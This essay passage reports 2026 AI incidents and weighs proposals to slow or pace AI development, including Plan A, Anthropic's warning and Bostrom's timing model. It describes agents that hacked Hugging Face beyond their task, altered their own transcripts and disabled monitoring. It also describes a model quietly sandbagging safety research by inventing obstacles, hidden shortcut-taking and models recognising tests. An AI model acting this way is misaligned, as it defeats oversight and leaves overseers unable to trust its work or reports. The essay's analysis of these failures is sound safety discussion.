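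The Hugging Face attack had features of both. Its causes would have been familiar to a factory inspector: the tasks were impossible, the safeguards were off, and the people who saw the warning signs didn't stop the work. The agents also got in one another's way and put enormous effort into bypassing a check that didn't exist. Yet hundreds of them divided up the work and spent days pursuing a goal that OpenAI hadn't set. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

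The attack also grew out of cheating, which the Hot Mess paper says researchers should focus on. A commenter on Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue" was the right word for agents that were just trying very hard to finish a task. The commenter may be right, and the distinction would help engineers decide what to fix, but it wouldn't have made much difference to Hugging Face.

### Failures that nobody sees

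People can only learn from failures they notice, and two findings from late 2026 suggest that failures could become harder to notice even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

In October, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone watching only the first number would have wrongly thought that the training had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize models for what they write while reasoning. NASA took pilots' names off their error reports for a similar reason, so that fear of punishment wouldn't keep pilots from reporting mistakes.

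In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16 percent when they were described as capability work.

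The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Its monitors mostly missed the problem. The gap had grown during training, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Companies increasingly use AI to do safety research, so a model that quietly does it badly could slow the search for other faults, and the people relying on it might blame the delay on the difficulty of the research.

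A related weakness of testing is that a model may recognize the test. According to Crawford's notes, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misalignment. But the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested, so Apollo considered its results weak evidence either way and gave no formal verdict.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model does something dangerous in one task in a hundred, but never when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes none of the tests, a tester who runs 500 should see about five incidents and has less than a 1 percent chance of seeing none. If it recognizes 80 percent of them, only 100 tests can reveal the behavior, and the chance of seeing no incidents rises to 37 percent. If it recognizes all of them, running more tests won't help.

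Tests can also become too easy. Crawford quotes Chris Painter, who works on preparing for advanced AI, warning that the water "might boil before we can get the thermometer in". Painter says models now score near the top on almost any set of questions about dangerous abilities, so testers learn little from high scores. They have to rely on quick but rough surveys of researchers, or on slow, expensive controlled experiments that measure how much AI helps people do harm. He also asks whether, once testers can no longer rule out a danger, society will wait to act until someone can show from start to finish that it is real.

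Painter wrote that in February. The attack on Hugging Face supports his claim, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and learned far more about it from what the agents did outside the test.

### Compared with flying

So far, people have been able to recover from AI accidents, which is the first condition that let airlines learn from theirs. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. The agents obtained some private data, but nobody died. The one-chance objection is about accidents people can't recover from, so a run of survivable ones can't refute it.

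AI investigators have more to work with than aviation investigators in one respect, because they can have a full transcript of everything an agent did, and often of its reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, each of them extremely long. They couldn't read them all in the time available, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also altered their own transcripts, whereas aircraft don't alter their flight recorders. Monitoring can fail too. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Like the Viking lander's update, this failure affected the means of correcting other faults.

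AI has had many near misses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says Anthropic has reported similar escapes and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every incident and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. Airlines already share data this way through the FAA's program.

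Aviation and AI differ more in how failures are investigated. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes the causes whether or not the airline likes it. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the questions they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and that it shared more than a thousand uncensored transcripts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, asked for access like the Safety Board's, required by law if companies won't agree to it. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish this level of detail.

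Wijk and colleagues also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators back. They say this influenced some of their edits, though they stand by their conclusions.

A lawsuit may add to that worry. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling it a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

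If California wins, companies will have a stronger financial reason to prevent such incidents, as factory owners did after workers' compensation was introduced. But Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's published findings against it, so other companies may decide to publish less. In aviation, American law deals with this problem by keeping the Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages while still letting victims sue, but AI has no equivalent rule.

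Airlines also fly the same designs for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects thousands of later flights. AI companies copy a model even more exactly, and a fix to one copy can reach all of them. But when a company trains a stronger model, the fix may not carry over. Within five months of the attack, OpenAI had moved on from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. When it ran its matched coding tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, it found essentially no difference between safety research and other work, a result that would not have warned its staff about GPT-6 Astra.

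## Why do these writers stop short of a slowdown?

Crawford doesn't ask developers to put off the next AI model until people have caught up, even though the lessons of one model may not apply to the next. In his 2022 essay he wrote that safety won't come from banning broad areas of research or from "a general, across-the-board slowdown of progress". He added that where it does make sense to halt research, the ban should be "either narrow or temporary".

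He said a narrow ban could cover, for example, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, because the risks are large and obvious and biology can advance without such experiments. He also said a temporary ban could last until researchers have worked out safety procedures, as at Asilomar.

This rule is hard to apply to AI. Taken literally, it would permit a temporary ban on a whole field, so a worldwide pause in training stronger AI could qualify. Crawford would probably resist that reading, since he rejects broad bans in the same passage. But he doesn't say how narrow a ban must be or how long it can last.

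People also disagree about how broad a pause on AI would be. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI able to do human work would raise economic growth tenfold or more and eventually drive most invention. On that view, pausing AI today would be like pausing electricity in 1880, when it looked like one technology among many. The comparison is strongest for the most worrying AI, since a system that could drive most invention could also do the most damage. It fits actual proposals less well, because they would usually stop the training of stronger systems but let people keep using existing ones.

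### What Crawford has against slowing down

One of his reasons is that different fields need different protections, such as shielding for X-ray technicians and trials for new drugs. Slowing everything would hold back protective work along with dangerous work, whereas differential technological development is meant to separate them. This reason has less force within AI. A company can stop a model from helping with weapons without restricting its other uses, but if the company isn't sure the model will obey its makers, that doubt applies to every use.

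He also thinks people overlook the harm that delay does. In his 2023 plea on The Roots of Progress, he wrote that societies had stunted nuclear power, delayed lifesaving treatments and stopped useful clinical trials in the name of safety. Delay can also leave people less safe. A cure for cancer, for example, would also protect people from new carcinogens that nobody has noticed yet.

In 2023, Crawford most feared a government agency that would have to review every AI system and demand proof of safety before approving it. Microsoft had already called for a new agency, and OpenAI had proposed an international authority. Crawford thought AI could end up like nuclear power, "where nothing gets approved and progress stalls for decades". He preferred the American transport department's approach to self-driving cars, which let companies keep developing them and put them on the road in small, cautious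 steps.

An agency for AI would have the same reason as the FDA to lean toward refusal. Suppose an AI system for hospitals has a 99 percent chance of saving 100 lives and a 1 percent chance of failing and killing 1,000 people. On average it would save 99 people and kill 10, so the public should want it. But an official who approves it runs a 1 percent risk of a scandal, while one who refuses runs no risk, because nobody can name the patients it would have saved.

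Crawford adds that safety campaigns attract "bootleggers and Baptists". Economists use this phrase for an alliance between people who sincerely want a ban and people who would profit from it, as when laws against selling alcohol benefited both preachers and illegal liquor sellers. He also points out that people demanded limits long before modern regulators existed. In 1820s Britain, before any passenger locomotive was running, one commentator hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

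The case against approval agencies is good but incomplete. Agencies can also be too lenient, as the FAA was when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, so which way they err depends on who is pressuring their officials. If the 1 percent in the hospital example is a chance of killing everybody, refusal is the right answer, and a bias toward refusal protects people.

His last reason is political. He called solutions "the only politically viable path" because people were already worried about AI and would adopt another plan if nobody offered them one that let development continue. Events since then partly support his view. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration spent two months in the summer of 2026 restricting the most advanced models and releasing some of them, with few rules and little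 transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were in effect approving AI models without an approval agency or a published standard, which is hard to defend even for people who oppose having either.

Crawford was less accurate about which plans would be workable. In 2023 he expected the workable ones to come from technologists who wanted to keep building. By the summer of 2026, chief scientists at some of the leading AI companies were asking governments to prepare to slow the companies down.

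### When would a pause count as progress?

Crawford counts drug testing as progress even though it delays new drugs, so he can't easily rule out an AI pause in principle. A pause that produced safer AI would seem to count as progress too.

A drug trial delays a drug, but it also tests it. If a company locked a new drug in a warehouse for eight years and then sold it untested, patients would go without it all that time and be no safer. A pause on AI likewise makes people safer only if somebody uses the time to work on safety, so its goal matters. It also needs a recognizable end point and some way to stop others from continuing AI development in the meantime.

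All of this was easy at Asilomar, but the equivalent for AI is harder to write down. One Google DeepMind researcher pointed out that people can test whether an AI behaves well now, but not whether it will go on behaving well when it matters. A pause "until we solve alignment" would therefore have no agreed test for when to end. An official who had to certify that companies had solved alignment would face the same pressure to refuse as one asked to approve a drug, and a pause that everyone meant to be temporary could lead to the agency Crawford feared.

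A fixed date avoids that problem, but it ends the pause whether or not anyone has learned anything. The pause on leaded gasoline in the 1920s ended after about a year, long before scientists could detect the gasoline's slow harm.

### The proposals of 2026

Several groups have now proposed slowing AI, or at least being able to.

In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. In July, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A". In September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws sent the companies an open letter, posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*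 (2025) is the strictest of the five.

| Proposal | When the slowdown would end | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | When AI development can go ahead without the risks of superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China, which would track AI chips and limit the size of training runs |
| Plan A | When AI systems are provably safe enough to trust, in about 2040 | The United States and China, by inspecting each other's data centers |
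| Anthropic's | Not yet settled | Companies in several countries, once they can check on one another |
| AI employees' statement | No slowdown requested yet | Not yet settled; the signers want governments to develop the tools |
| State legislators' letter | When progress on safety has clearly overtaken the race for capability | The AI companies, by agreement |

The employees' statement fits Crawford's rule most easily. Its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They don't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, a policy advocate who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but did want the option. Building these tools isn't a ban, and someone who accepts temporary bans should want them to work.

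The signers are a small minority of the labs' staff, but they include many senior people, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a rough count in which the signers made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most signers, also endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording.

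Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the statement is far too mild. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilization, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz supports the mild wording because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. Some signers share Crawford's worry about where such efforts lead. One OpenAI employee promised to oppose a permanent pause and a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates".

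Anthropic says a pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Crawford's rule raises much the same questions. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

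Anthropic also warns that a pause could make everyone less safe if the most careful companies slowed down and the least careful caught up. Cheating would be tempting because anyone who continued in secret could take the lead, and a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Governments took decades to build the methods and trust needed to verify arms treaties, and Anthropic doubts there is that much time. By May 2026, its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's own software, though they were still much worse than skilled people at choosing what to work on.

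### How slow is too slow?

Plan A is the most detailed of these proposals, and the only one that gives much attention to the danger of going too slowly. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it but isn't listed as an author, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips, since most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a city. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed sites that both could inspect. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander expects it to take only one or two years to develop.

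In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, companies would keep training and selling AI under a ceiling on its abilities, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted people. Huge numbers of AIs at that level, confined to guarded data centers, would then work on alignment until people could trust stronger ones. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

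These writers think the delay can't last much longer because the agreement would probably collapse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might need little more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so a system that now needs a giant data center might one day fit in a university laboratory, where no inspector would find it. Alexander adds that waiting longer for AI means living longer with nuclear weapons and pandemics that AI might help control.

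Crawford could have written these reasons himself, and they make Plan A temporary in a stronger sense than a promise to stop when things are safe. But Alexander thinks that once AI systems are aligned and in charge of the most dangerous decisions, humans should let them take until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence if they say they need to. The weak point is that the AIs would then be deciding when the slowdown ended, and people would have no independent way to judge whether it had gone on too long.

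The authors also say they want growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says the economy could double every year during the slowdown. In a footnote to the scenario, as quoted by a reader of the announcement, the world economy grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year. That is less than doubling but far faster than any growth in history. According to another summary of the interview, published under the same title, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

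Alexander agrees with Crawford about the past. He calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets" and says that even a little of it causes poverty and death. But he doesn't think this history settles the question for AI, or that a rule against stopping technology "unless it's justified" would, since everyone who wants to stop something thinks their case is justified. Crawford's rule is more demanding because it requires a narrow target or an end point as well as a reason.

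The remaining disagreement is mostly about what AI will soon be able to do. Alexander's slow path includes cancer cures by 2035. He says that if AI instead brings only a few useful products in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. In that case, capping AI at the level of human genius would hold back very little, and the main drawbacks of Plan A would be the licensing, the inspections and the power they gave to two governments.

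### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom asks how long people should wait before building it. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The condition is old age and disease, which kill everybody eventually and which superintelligence might cure. Waiting saves lives if safety research makes the surgery less dangerous, but people die while they wait. People should therefore wait as long as another year of research lowers the risk enough to save more lives than old age and disease take in that year.

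Consider a simplified example with invented risks. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining risk. About 0.75 percent of living people die each year. Suppose also that if superintelligence succeeds, the people still alive would live so long that the years before it hardly matter. The last column shows the chance that a typical person alive today would live to benefit.

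| Years of waiting | Risk of catastrophe | People still alive | Chance of benefiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| 8 | 3.4% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

The best wait is eight years. After a 30-year wait, the technology is almost perfectly safe, but so many people have died that going ahead at once would have been slightly better for the rest of the world.

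The best length of delay depends heavily on the speed of safety research. If each year of research removed only 3 percent of the remaining risk, the benefits and drawbacks of the first year of waiting would almost exactly balance, so people might as well go ahead immediately. If the risk also started at 80 percent instead of 20, they should wait about 45 years. Bostrom's more elaborate models follow the same pattern. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 445* that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow.

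Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly toward very capable AI, then be ready to slow down briefly just before building it up to full strength, when they know most about the remaining dangers. He worries that if a pause comes before it is useful, people may conclude that pauses don't work. An early pause could also leave behind bad regulations, or exempt the military, which would then have powerful AI that nobody else did. And it would expose people to the dangers of existing AI for longer, without the better defenses that stronger systems might provide. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who later co-wrote its call for the option to pause, noted that critics could compare this plan to catching a falling knife, which has to be done at just the right moment.

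One clear advantage of pausing late is that researchers can do more with the time. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless, because pausing for a year in the days of GPT-2, an early language model, wouldn't have changed anything. The commentator writes that AI agents have since sped up the best alignment researchers so much that an extra six months might decide the outcome.

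### "A very bad paper"

In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz mainly objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. If future people count for nothing, he says, everyone should accept worldwide infertility in exchange for one extra second of life each. He also thinks Bostrom chose a misleading number for how long people would live if AI development succeeds. Bostrom assumed about 1,400 years, the average if nobody's risk of death ever rose above that of a healthy 20-year-old.

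Someone with 40 years left who could gain 1,400 comes out ahead, in average years of life, even if the chance of being killed is 97 percent. Mowshowitz replies that almost nobody thinks this way. Most people, when asked, would accept only a risk below 1 percent, and hardly anyone spends much of their wealth on anti-aging research. Other critics he quotes add that parents want their children to have good lives, and that earlier generations, reasoning like this, would have risked the existence of everyone born since.

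Bostrom answered that he wouldn't argue that his assumption about whose lives count is correct. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he told readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had left out the perspective of humanity's long-term survival to keep the paper short. Mowshowitz grants some of this but thinks the presentation made it predictable that people would read the paper as a call to speed up.

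Suppose, in this example, that what matters is whether humanity survives. Deaths from old age during the wait would then not count against waiting, because new people are born, and the main reason not to wait would be other threats to humanity. If those threats carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model, the best wait rises from eight years to 17 when safety research is fast, and from nothing to 60 years when research removes only 3 percent of the risk from AI each year. People who disagree about future generations could therefore still agree on a fairly short pause if safety research moved quickly, but they would disagree almost completely if it moved slowly.

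Both versions of Bostrom's model support a pause of some length, so the model is a poor argument for never slowing down. It better supports Crawford's view that delay harms people, and it is a reason to ask how much safety research can achieve in a year, which nobody has measured.

### Has anyone changed their mind?

Crawford has given no known public response to the July proposals. Crawford (2026), an enthusiastic essay from March about six weeks of building software with AI agents, doesn't discuss a slowdown. He thought whole teams of agents might be doing the work of a software company within about a year, and that it was "now impossible not to see" that this would change the world.

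James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, has changed his forecast about an AI slowdown more than his opinion of one. In Pethokoukis (2026), *FP! Week In Review #43*, published days after the employees' statement, he wrote that he still favored continued AI progress. He had been deeply skeptical that governments would do much to delay it, for reasons including political polarization, competition with China and his experience of attempts to regulate social media. But in the title of one of his essays that week, he conceded that fear of self-improving AI "might actually lead to a slowdown".

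Dean Ball has gone further. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he describes his approach to AI policy as techno-optimist, and earlier in 2026 he publicly opposed some of the government's actions against AI companies. He then joined OpenAI and signed the employees' statement. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. He also thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. He now wants governments to prepare for a slowdown, but he still hasn't called for one.

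Mowshowitz takes the risk of extinction far more seriously than most progress writers, but he too had thought it premature to force companies to slow down. After the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that OpenAI might need to stop and fix its alignment problems, and that the other companies should check whether they needed to do the same.

### Does restraint make AI less safe?

In September 2026, Matthew Petti of the libertarian magazine Reason argued that the AI safety movement was making AI less safe. He thinks that restricting research would keep the technology in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly, and that the public would understand less about what AI can do and lack the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. He also doubts several of the assumptions behind the fear of superintelligence, including that an AI improving itself would set off an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.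 If he is right, the restrictions would do this harm to prevent a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway.

Many AI companies share part of this view. In July, 235 of them signed a letter defending open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's argument that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", since attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. The signers also had commercial reasons, since Microsoft organized the letter and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, signed it. OpenAI signed too, though it also supported the employees' statement.

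Plan A partly addresses these objections. The present race isn't open either, since companies develop their strongest systems in private. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work, which would let the public know much more than it does now. The plan would also spread AI development across several companies and countries, so no single company would have a monopoly. But the United States and China would still control the chips, and Alexander describes the other countries as observers without real votes. One reader of the announcement expected the government to take over the companies.

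The hardest part of the disagreement is whether to release a model's weights. If they are released, researchers can study the model and build defenses, as Petti wants, but someone else can remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars. Keeping the weights private prevents that, but the public then has to trust whoever holds them.

Critics also accuse supporters of pacing of wanting regulations that keep out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed the statement because he agrees with it and that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. That is probably true, but rules can shut out new companies whatever their supporters intend, just as sincere Baptists helped bootleggers by supporting bans on Sunday alcohol sales.

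The design of a slowdown matters more here than anyone's motives. The state legislators want the AI companies to make a pacing agreement among themselves immediately, to last until safety has caught up. That would be faster than a treaty, but antitrust law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and one OpenAI employee who signed the July statement listed antitrust among the obstacles. An agreement that governments negotiated and outsiders could inspect would take longer, but Petti would have less to object to.
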